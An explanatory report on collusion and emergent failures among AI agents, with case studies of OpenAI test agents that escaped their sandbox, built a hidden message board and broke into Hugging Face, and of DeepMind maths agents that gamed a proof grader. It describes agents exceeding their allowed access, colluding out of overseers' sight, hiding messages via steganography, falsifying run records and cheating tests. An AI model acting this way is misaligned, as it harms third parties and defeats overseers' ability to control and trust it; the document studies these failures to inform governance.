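# Collusion, Byzantine faults and emergent group behaviour among AI agents, and how they might be governed

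## What counts as collusion, a Byzantine fault or emergent group behaviour

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on an environment, such as a codebase, a website or a market. Most current agents combine a large language model, which chooses the next action, with ordinary software that carries out the action and returns the result to the model. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. As companies deploy more agents, more of them share an environment, and a group of agents can go wrong in ways that its members do not. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete. A Byzantine fault occurs when a member of the group behaves arbitrarily, for instance by telling different things to different members. Emergent group behaviour is behaviour that nobody could have found by examining the group's members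 one at a time. The three terms come from different fields and are used to answer different questions, so a single event can fall under more than one of them.

Large groups of agents are still unusual in ordinary business. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected agents to one another. Coding tools were the main exception. They caution that words such as "plan" and "collude", when applied to agents, describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects and do not imply human-like understanding or intent.

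### How agents affect one another

Reid and colleagues use the term "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another. A link can be a message, but it can also be a shared file that one agent edits and a second agent, perhaps working for somebody else in the same company, then reads. In a market, the link is the price, since every seller's agent can see what the others charge. Agents on common infrastructure may interact through it even when their operators meant to keep them apart. For example, Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that the UK AI Security Institute found copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate with other agents across test runs.

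It matters who controls the channel between agents. A company can close a channel between two of its own agents. It has to rely on a contract or a platform's rules when the channel leads to another company's agent, and it may have nothing to rely on when the channel leads to an unknown agent on the open web.

A swarm is a group of many agents that act in one environment and adjust to one another, without a fixed hierarchy that people designed. A team in which one agent assigns tasks and the others report back is not a swarm in this sense, though it could become one if its members began to adjust to each other. A swarm of AI agents can easily be large, because one specification can run as thousands of copies, each with its own working context. A flaw in the specification then appears in every copy.

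### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete, and by how far the agents' objectives overlap. Suppose, for example, that five shops sell the same kettle on an online marketplace, and each shop has an agent that sets its prices.

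Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to act on it together. If one owner ran all five shops and wanted to clear a warehouse, the agents might all discount the kettles and leave the toasters unsold. Hammond and colleagues tested two driving models in a small demonstration, one trained on the American convention of pulling right for an ambulance and the other on an Indian convention of pulling left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. The models were old (GPT-3.5), and better communication may well prevent this sort of failure.

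Conflict involves agents whose objectives only partly overlap. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly as any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another. The five sellers would be in conflict if each agent queried the marketplace's price feed so often that it slowed down for everybody. In GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution, the best of 15 models tested in 2024 kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

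The problem with collusion is that the agents cooperate successfully. The term has no universal definition, but Hammond and colleagues describe its usual sense as secretive cooperation at somebody else's expense, which is "explicit" if the parties communicate and "tacit" if they do not. For AI agents, a workable definition is coordination against the interests or instructions of their principals or of third parties. The definition needs to include third parties because a price-fixing agent may serve its principal very well while customers pay higher prices.

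Hammond and colleagues keep these failures apart from seven risk factors, which are conditions that can lead to any of them:

- Agents know different things (information asymmetries).
- Small changes in who is connected to whom alter the whole group's behaviour (network effects).
- Training and competition favour bad habits (selection pressures).
- Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops (destabilising dynamics).
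- Agents cannot make promises that others will believe (commitment and trust).
- Goals or abilities appear only in the combination (emergent agency).
- The number and variety of agents open new routes for attack (multi-agent security).

### Five explanations for one high price

Suppose each shop pays £20 wholesale for the kettle and competition would normally push the price to about £23, but all five agents charge £30. The right response depends on the cause, which a customer can't tell from the prices alone.

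The simplest possibility is that each owner gave its agent an **instruction** to charge £30. If the owners chose that price separately, this is ordinary pricing, even if the price is high. If they chose it together, the owners have formed a cartel, but the agents are not colluding. The remedy is to read the instructions and apply competition law to the owners. Replacing the agents would not help, because the new ones would receive the same instruction.

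Alternatively, the owners asked only for profit, and the agents reached an **explicit agreement** by exchanging messages. This is explicit collusion by the agents themselves, and it leaves a record. Reid and colleagues recommend monitoring the channels, reading the agents' written reasoning, and replacing free text with fixed message formats that leave little room for a bargain. They warn that training an agent against what the monitor sees gives it an incentive to find other ways to collude, such as steganography, the hiding of a message inside innocent-looking text. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time. Both models are now several generations old, and the higher rate for the newer one gives some reason for concern about current models.

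**Tacit matching** needs no messages. Suppose five shops sell kettles to a hundred buyers a day, who choose the cheapest and divide evenly when prices tie. At £30, each shop sells twenty kettles and earns £200 a day. A shop that drops to £29 takes all the buyers and earns at a rate of £900 a day until the others match it, after which every shop earns £180 a day. If the rivals take a day to respond, the cut brings in an extra £700, and the lower price takes thirty-five days to cancel that gain. If their agents respond within an hour, the cut brings in only about £29 extra, which the lower price cancels in about a day and a half. An agent can learn this by trial and error and stop cutting its price.

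Something like this seems to have happened at German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting software widely in 2017. Margins rose afterwards where stations faced few competitors. Hammond and colleagues, citing a 2020 version of the research, put the rise at 28% in markets with two stations. Reid and colleagues, citing the version published in 2024, give roughly 36% for markets with two or three. The software did not use language models, though language-model agents have since set prices above competitive levels in simulations. Margins are also better evidence of the effect than of how it came about.

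Searching the message logs won't reveal tacit matching. The marketplace itself has to look at the pattern of prices across all sellers, because the shops profit from the arrangement and have little reason to report it. It can suspend agents whose prices move in step. It can also change the market's rules. Hammond and colleagues cite work in which coarser price steps obstructed collusion, and limiting how often agents may reprice would probably help too, based on the arithmetic above.

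A fourth explanation is that the five shops run **identical models**. Each agent receives the same product description and the same request for profit, and each arrives at £30 by the same reasoning, which it would have done even without seeing a rival's price. This can be tested by hiding the other prices from one agent and checking whether its own price changes. If it doesn't, this is a correlated failure, meaning that many agents fail together because they share a model, a prompt or an environment. Because the agents did not coordinate, monitoring their messages or penalising collusion would not address the cause. Hammond and colleagues suggest using diverse models, releasing updates gradually and monitoring for correlated behaviour.

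The line between emergent group behaviour and collusion is somewhat blurred. Hammond and colleagues discuss how an agent that knows its opponents resemble it could conclude that they will probably choose as it does, and cooperate for that reason. Five copies of an agent that kept prices high because of this reasoning would be coordinating, even without exchanging messages or watching one another.

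Lastly, one agent may have fed the others **false data**. Suppose it collects the wholesale price for all five shops and reports £27 instead of the true £20. The other four agents add their usual £3 and charge £30. The lying agent also charges £30, but makes £10 on each kettle. This is a Byzantine fault. Computer scientists took the name from a 1982 allegory about generals who surround a city and must all attack or all retreat. If four generals favour attack and four favour retreat, a treacherous ninth can tell the first group that he votes to attack and the second that he votes to retreat, so that only half the army attacks.

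The label describes an agent's conduct, whatever its motive. The fifth agent may have raised the figure for profit, misread a table or come under an intruder's control, but the other four face the same problem in each case. They can compare the reports they received and follow a protocol that lets the sound members agree despite the faulty ones, provided that the faulty ones are few enough (fewer than a third, if nobody signs messages). But the figure they agree on may still be wrong. If the agent sent £27 to two shops and £25 to the other two, comparing reports will expose the inconsistency. If it sent £27 to all four, they will agree on £27 and will need an outside source, such as the wholesaler's invoice, to discover the error.

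Some of what competition authorities have learned from human cartels applies to AI agents. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among language models in Cournot markets, where firms choose how much to produce rather than what to charge, describes a scheme by Idowu and colleagues that adapts five families of remedy to AI agents: sanctions, leniency for whistleblowers, monitoring and audit, changes to market structure, and governance. The paper also notes that it is hard to establish which agent is responsible, that agents can change identity, and that harmful collusion can look much like useful cooperation. The five sellers illustrate the limits of these remedies. Leniency requires an agreement that somebody could confess to, so it can work against the explicit bargain but not against identical models. Sanctions require an identifiable culprit that cannot return under a new name.

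### Why safe members may not make a safe group

Tacit matching is collusion, but unlike the other explanations it is also emergent group behaviour, because the persistent high price appears only when several agents of this kind meet. An inspector who examined a single agent would find a rule such as "match any cut, follow any rise", which resembles the promise many respectable shops make to match their rivals. With identical models, by contrast, examining one agent is enough to explain the harm, which is the sum of five equal mistakes. The term "emergent" therefore indicates the level at which an investigator should look, not whether the behaviour is harmful or whether anyone cooperated. Hammond and colleagues give the example of termites, which build mounds as a colony though a single termite may be unable to.

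In February 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among agents built on language models, and called the discussion speculative. Eighteen months later, Anderson argued that events had confirmed their warning that groups of agents could combine or collude to develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single member has.

In a harmless episode from 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon each adjusted the price of a biology textbook in response to the other, and ended up asking $24 million for it. This could happen if one bot always priced 1% below its rival, to be the cheapest, and the other always priced 25% above, perhaps because its seller had a better reputation. Tested against a rival with a fixed price of $100, the bots would ask $99 and $125, which both look sensible. Against each other, they would multiply the price by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, in every round, and a $100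 book would pass $24 million in fewer than sixty rounds. Testing each bot alone would not reveal the fault, which is that the product of their two multipliers is greater than one.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". Anderson distinguishes two cases. A group may lack a good property that all its members have, such as corrigibility (readiness to accept correction from people), or it may have a dangerous ability that none of them has. Hammond and colleagues report a test in which two language models produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time when each worked alone, and 43% of the time when combined. But groups do not always gain abilities this way. Anderson notes an Anthropic result in which a coordinated swarm found about as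 many software vulnerabilities as separate agents did, once the researchers adjusted for the amount of text each had processed.

If testing agents individually is not enough, some protection has to be placed between the agents or around them. A protocol safeguard is a technical rule that determines which messages or actions are valid and applies automatically when agents interact. For example, the marketplace's software may reject a second price change within the hour. A governance mechanism is an arrangement for setting rules, finding breaches, imposing consequences and hearing disputes, such as a marketplace panel that can suspend a seller's agent and must hear the seller's appeal. An attestation is a verifiable statement, usually signed, about what an agent is, what it runs on or what it has done. The marketplace could use attestations to learn that all five sellers had rented the same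 model.

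## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, and OpenAI had meant each of them to work alone. But about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. This was explicit collusion that went against the instructions of the agents' principal and harmed a third party.

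Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how the agents organised themselves. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI's own technical report spans a longer period and covers security and training in more detail.

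### How isolated agents found one another

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives a piece of software with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", which it submits as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. From 7 July its researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells to the public.

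Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test's creators estimate that in 30 to 40% of cases, the specified flaw can't yield the flag. An agent with such a task and a large budget kept searching, and one of the few things it could reach was a package store, an internal service from which agents install software. All the agents shared one copy of this service, which did not hide one user's activity from another, so it linked them without anyone having planned it.

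Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed traces of other agents in the store and left a note asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Other agents had started a separate message board in the same store about five hours earlier. The agent that left the note did not know about that board, so agents had the idea independently more than once. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on the main board alone.

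OpenAI traces the practice to 12 May, before this test began, when an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own. An internal team observed some of this in late May. On 27 June, security staff following up an alert saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' traffic then crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. It concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet grasped that the board existed or what it meant. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

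OpenAI controlled this channel, but it erased the board only as a side effect of fixing something else, and the agents had a new board within a day of the restart.

### A mistaken belief about the scorer

Within hours, agents on the new board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any ExploitGym task, including the impossible ones. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that an automated scorer would study the record of each run and reject any flag that the agent had not obtained through the specified flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, yet most of what the group did afterwards, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get round it.

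So many agents shared the error probably in part because most of them ran on the same model and relied on the same paper. This is an example of correlated failure, and it meant that a second agent's agreement added little evidence. Agents also passed the belief on as settled fact in the notes they left for newcomers. The belief was hard to test because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer.

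Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find that moment in the record and disqualify them whatever they did later. Some warned new arrivals not to look at the flag.

### How the group divided its work

About ten hours after the founder's first note, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and left the research to it. The new agent became the board's main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, mostly for projects to deceive or tamper with the scorer. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July, about 5% by 11 July, and about 10% across its active periods.

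Those shares understate its influence, because agents that accepted its assignments often handed parts of them to others. Of 30 runs the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 50%. The group was still a swarm, since no person had designed a hierarchy for it, but a loose hierarchy had developed within it. Other agents took over as coordinators once the attack on Hugging Face began.

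The agents also developed rules for sharing files and tools. Each resource could have an "owner" in charge of it, and agents used HOLD to tell others to wait, STOP to tell them to break off, and VETO to block a proposal. In one case, a shared file that only its owner was supposed to change disappeared, and the owner did not respond. A teammate with a copy weighed whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing, looked up how long an agent had waited in an earlier case, and announced a countdown. No agent vetoed the plan, so the teammate uploaded the copy. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and placed a HOLD on further changes.

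These rules often failed too. One agent proposed a fairly risky step, gave the others about forty seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. The agents had rules and even respected precedent, but the board had no way to enforce anything, so compliance depended on each agent's willingness to read the messages and follow them.

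New conventions spread by imitation. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent created one, apparently independently, and others copied it. On 13 July, after an agent had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted public keys, and they sent 429 signed messages, a small fraction of the board's total. Such signatures show only that the same key-holder wrote two messages, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

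### Recruiters and volunteers

An agent's run ended when it submitted, so no agent could learn by itself how the scorer had treated its submission. A group could find out if one member finished early, or risked crashing, while the others watched. This is the clearest advantage the group had over a single agent. Wijk and colleagues think that a lone agent could not have run some of these experiments, however long it had.

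The coordinator often assigned a long-running agent as a "recruiter" to find agents that had nearly spent their budgets and persuade them to volunteer. Some recruiters applied considerable pressure. One agent promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly ruin its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others, and asked it to keep its word. The first agent's reasoning suggests that it gave in. One volunteer for a different experiment never reported back, and within ten minutes other agents were warning on the board against repeating it.

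Several agents described such acts in their reasoning as altruistic. But many volunteers were "poisoned" and expected to fail anyway, so by their own estimate they gave up very little. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated for some time before deciding that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero" and that a sacrifice was therefore rational. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments also prepared to run it on itself, but cancelled it minutes before submitting because it judged that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit.

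Smaller favours are harder to explain in this way. Agents routinely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the investigators did not notice any agent that used the work of others while concentrating on its own problem. Explicit trades of favours occurred but were a very small part of the traffic.

### Joining the attack

Agents on the board were looking for records of earlier ExploitGym runs, from which they could learn how the scorer worked, and had identified Hugging Face as a possible source. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them. Early the next morning the same agent gained access to part of the company's systems, and another agent confirmed the result. Hundreds then dropped their other projects to join the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack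 began, over 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. The share involved had been about 20% until the break-in. By that afternoon roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. OpenAI confirms that the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories.

Wijk and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's apparent motives. An agent could receive several labels.

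| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure for the group to share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. The most common motive they list is getting information about the scorer, for about 60% of the agents, whereas OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because a record of an earlier run could serve both purposes. But the group could already produce the flag for any task, so information about the scorer is the more plausible main aim.

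Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that their task did not extend to Hugging Face's systems, and some asked themselves whether the attack was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using the credentials that the group had stolen.

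One agent declined to join after noticing that another agent seemed to control a Hugging Face account and had used it to upload malicious datasets. It judged this to be malicious activity and decided to stay away. Up to about fifty of the 533 agents did not join, and some of the rest of these may have had similar reasons, but Wijk and colleagues describe only this refusal.

The board's rules did prevent one wrongful act. An agent that had gained the ability to send email from somebody else's account asked the board whether it could write to a researcher to request access to a dataset. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access, and the first agent obeyed. Both agents were using a system that agents had broken into, so they seem to have objected more to deceiving a person than to breaking into a company.

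No agent alerted a human, whereas some of the Google DeepMind agents in the next section did report cheating. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting someone. These agents reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had nobody to report to, and none looked for a way to report. Some treated the message board as the proper authority.

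The attack lost most of its force at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators identified as its main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know the cause but suspect that something outside the agents shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. By then the agents had found no general way past the scorer and had learned nothing useful about it from searching Hugging Face. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified parts of the records of their own runs, though only in small tests as far as the investigators could see.

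### How far the investigation can be trusted

Most of the evidence about the agents' conduct comes from Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third they received many more, bringing the total to about 1,300. They then sampled 100 messages from the board at random and could link 99 to an agent in this set. They discovered the falsified records only during this last visit. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of some project, was the coordinator's name.

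Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI requested the investigation and restricted it to a period around the attack. The agreed terms excluded the earlier message boards in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text and let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim. They state that OpenAI withheld nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they indicate otherwise.

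Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One of them did not make clear that a plainly malicious act was malicious. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. The figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages rest largely on text searches, so they deserve more confidence than the figure of 700 attackers or the table of motives, which depend on the model's judgement.

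There are also reasons to question the investigation's independence. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by the investigators' estimate. The investigators also acknowledge knowing that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting, editing and redaction decisions. They stand by their substantive claims and conclusions, but readers have to take this partly on trust because they can't tell which decisions were affected.

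It helps that the investigators published findings that are awkward for OpenAI. OpenAI writes that it observed attempts to manipulate the record of an agent's actions, and that none of them affected the logs its graders or monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI had given them. The two statements may refer to different logs, but the disagreement matters because logs are the main evidence of what the agents did.

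### Why the agents cooperated

Impossible tasks largely explain which agents turned up on the board. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. The test's creators estimate that more than 198 tasks are impossible. Some of these may have been counted as solved because a model cheated and produced the right flag.

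But most agents with such tasks never joined the board. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly over at least 20,000 agents, about 4,400 of them had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 agents joined in total. Persistence explains part of the gap, because agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to find the board and take part.

An agent that can't complete its task could also say so. These agents probably looked for ways to cheat because of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in training by means that its developers did not intend. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training runs and found that cheating had become more common as they went on. Training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one example, an agent received full credit for copying a reference answer that it was not supposed to see. Reward-seeking explains less well why the agents helped one another. An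 agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to use its budget on other agents' tasks, even if a "poisoned" agent had little to lose by doing so.

OpenAI attributes the cooperation to another part of training, in which its models learn to divide a job among subagents that communicate through an official tool. OpenAI believes that this habit carried over to unapproved channels. In one training run that it reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Such training would explain why agents took orders from strangers. One agent that volunteered reasoned: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." However, the evidence comes only from OpenAI, because the outside investigators were not allowed to examine it.

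Anderson thinks it is important to know whether subagent training is the main cause. If it is, developers may be able to change the training. It would be more worrying if agents had learned that coordination is generally useful for getting things done. A case at another company is relevant but doesn't settle the question. In early August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pressured a volunteer maintainer of open-source software in an attempt to carry out a real attack during a security test. Copies of the model coordinated across test runs through public code repositories, and used accounts that other agents had created on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anderson considers the coordination less serious than in OpenAI's case. He also thinks Anthropic probably trains its models to work as subagents, though this is unconfirmed, so both cases could have the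 same cause.

The agents may also have followed one another's example, as Anderson suggests. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, and agents that arrived during the attack joined almost immediately. But Anderson notes that an agent would probably not have found the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so those in the group needed little persuading. In May, when there was no attack to join, an agent in training had already used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credentials to search for a file.

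The sudden rise also coincided with the posting of a method that worked. Agents may have joined because their peers were doing it or because the attack had just become possible, and we can't tell which from the timing. Only 21 of the 100 agents in the sample mentioned helping peers or the group, while 97 wanted information about the scorer. This suggests that the board mattered more for the opportunities it gave agents than for the excuses. One could test this by giving isolated agents the same opportunity, with and without messages from others.

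The behaviour depended heavily on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such attacks fell more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that customers' versions use. The result is encouraging but may not carry over to groups of agents.

### Whether rogue swarms become more ambitious

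The agents on the board had the modest goal of passing a test. Anderson argues that future rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He proposes three mechanisms for this, which he calls formation, drift and selection, but accepts that this incident gives only mixed evidence for them.

Formation concerns which agents seek help. An ambitious goal takes more computing power, skill and access than a modest one, so an agent with such a goal is more likely to get stuck alone and recruit others. The founder of the board did look for help after getting stuck, but it got stuck because its task was faulty, and its goal was no more ambitious than that of any other agent in the test. Anderson would reply that as models improve, they will get stuck on ordinary tasks less often, so the agents that still get stuck will increasingly be those with ambitious goals.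 That seems reasonable, provided that developers also stop assigning impossible tasks by mistake.

Drift is the more speculative idea that goals change inside a swarm. If agents occasionally acquire new goals, the ambitious ones will spread further because they give agents more reason to win others over. Anderson, writing without the findings of Wijk and colleagues, observes that this swarm kept its original aim. Those findings complicate his observation slightly, because the agents' methods became far more ambitious. Within three days, the agents progressed from asking for hints to running large research projects and then to attacking another company. This was enough to harm Hugging Face, even though the agents were still trying to get a passing score.

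Removing swarms or breaking them up selects for those that are more persistent and better hidden. Anderson's example is that OpenAI erased the original board without detecting it, and the agents then built another. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some OpenAI staff had seen the board before it was erased. It is also unclear that anything survived, since the agent that started the July board seems to have come up with the idea independently. However, OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier boards were active, so the habit may have persisted in the model after the messages were gone.

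Redwood Research argues that unsanctioned coordination among present-day models could help later models seize control, even if the present ones still care about little beyond the task at hand. They might weaken security systems, gain a lasting foothold inside the company or leave behind ideas that spread to future models. Some of this happened on a small scale after the July attack. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain control of the store.

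## Cheating and whistleblowing among Google DeepMind's hundred mathematics agents

*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which Google DeepMind published in September 2026, describes an experiment in which some agents reported their peers for cheating. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues had set a hundred agents to work on mathematical problems to see how a large group would collaborate. One agent found a way to cheat and about a dozen others adopted it, while 24 refused and protested.

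### A contest with open channels

All the agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model. Each had its own isolated computing environment and a mathematician persona, and together they had 71 conjectures to prove. These were written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), the conjectures ranged from simple problems to ones that nobody had yet proved.

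The agents could post on a public board, send one another direct messages and read a shared library. Whenever the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system copied it into the library. Agents could also report "bugs or grievances" through a feedback channel, which they understood to lead to the organisers.

The researchers told the agents to collaborate, but the agents were also competing, because only the first to solve a problem got credit for it and the problem then closed to the others. Their instructions required genuine proofs and warned that "any attempt to bypass verification will be detected" and would earn zero credit. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* points out that only the grader enforced this rule.

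### How the cheat spread

The run began at 11:18. By 12:15 the group had solved 37 problems honestly, or about one every minute and a half. Then an agent called prover-theta, which had been trying to get round a bug in how the grader read its answer, noticed a more serious flaw: the grader did not fully check whether a proof established the intended statement, so an agent could get credit for proving something trivial. By 12:43 the group had "solved" the other 34 problems, about one every fifty seconds, although these were presumably the harder ones. A simple monitor could have flagged the sudden acceleration without understanding any of the proofs.

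Much of the cheating spread through the library. Agents that consulted it for useful techniques found false proofs among the genuine ones, figured out how they worked and copied the method into their own notes. The grader had accepted the false proofs, so they had the same endorsement as the genuine ones. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the method also spread by direct message.

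Most of this was not collusion, because the cheating agents were competing with one another for credit, and an agent could copy a trick from the library without any agreement with the agent that had put it there. The direct messages were closer to collusion, because one agent used them to help another break their principal's instructions.

Paglieri and colleagues sorted the agents into four groups:

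| Group | Agents out of 100 | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the ban and used the cheat |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat, and warned peers, complained or stopped work |
| Unaware | 62 | Never noticed the cheat, and worked on honest proofs until the problems ran out |

Only 38 agents knew about the cheat and so could choose whether to use it. Of these, 14 did, or about 37%, well above the 14% in the headline. The other 63% objected to it. The groups overlap slightly, since Clark names two converts, prover-zeta and prover-iota, that cheated and also sent the organisers proposals for fixing the flaw.

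All hundred agents ran on the same model, so the differences between them probably came from their personas, the problems they worked on, what they happened to read, and chance. Testing one copy alone would not have shown how it would react to seeing others benefit from the flaw.

### Why the converts gave in

Of the 29 agents that knew about the cheat and at first held back, five ended up using it. One of them reasoned that the warning in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff", because it had seen other agents submit false proofs without any penalty. It was right about the warning, which the library showed to be false within minutes. The order that came with the warning still applied even though nobody enforced it, but the five agents evidently did not see it that way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had made the opposite mistake of believing in a check that didn't exist.

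The scoring rule added to the pressure. The last problem closed within 27 minutes of the cheating starting, and at a steady pace the average one would have closed in about half that time. An honest proof that needed another half hour would have come too late. Clark reports that some agents gave up on honest work after cheating agents repeatedly beat them to problems with a fraction of the effort. Another agent, watching the problems disappear, wrote, "I need to accelerate my cheating speed now!"

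The announced penalty was also too weak to deter an agent that expected to lose the race. If it cheated and was caught, it would get zero credit for the problem, but it would also get zero if it worked honestly and a rival finished first. It therefore risked almost nothing by cheating, even if it thought the grader would probably catch it. A penalty that also removed credit the agent had already earned would give it more to lose by cheating. So would a rule that divided the credit among all the agents that proved a conjecture within a fixed period, because an honest agent would then have time to finish.

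### Complaints that nobody read

The whistleblowers protested in several ways. Prover-beta examined the library, realised that many of the proofs were false and told three peers that "we have been swindled". It filed reports demanding disqualifications and wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving until integrity had returned. Prover-rho confirmed that the cheat worked, chose not to use it, posted a warning on the public board and left the simulation. Prover-phi asked the organisers to cancel the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. Several agents proposed repairs to the grader.

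None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody monitored the feedback channel during the run, and the researchers read the complaints only afterwards. The whistleblowers could warn their peers but could not formally dispute a claim, remove a false proof from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it.

Even an attentive organiser who read the first complaint would have had less than half an hour to understand it and act. Prover-rho's public warning stated that all the problems had already been solved, so by then there was nothing left to protect. A complaints channel for agents this fast probably needs an automatic first step. For example, the system could withhold credit for a proof as soon as an agent challenges it, and keep the proof out of the library until a person or a stricter grader has examined it.

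Still, these agents complained to people, which no agent did during the attack on Hugging Face. Having a channel for grievances may explain much of the difference, though the models, their training and the task also differed.

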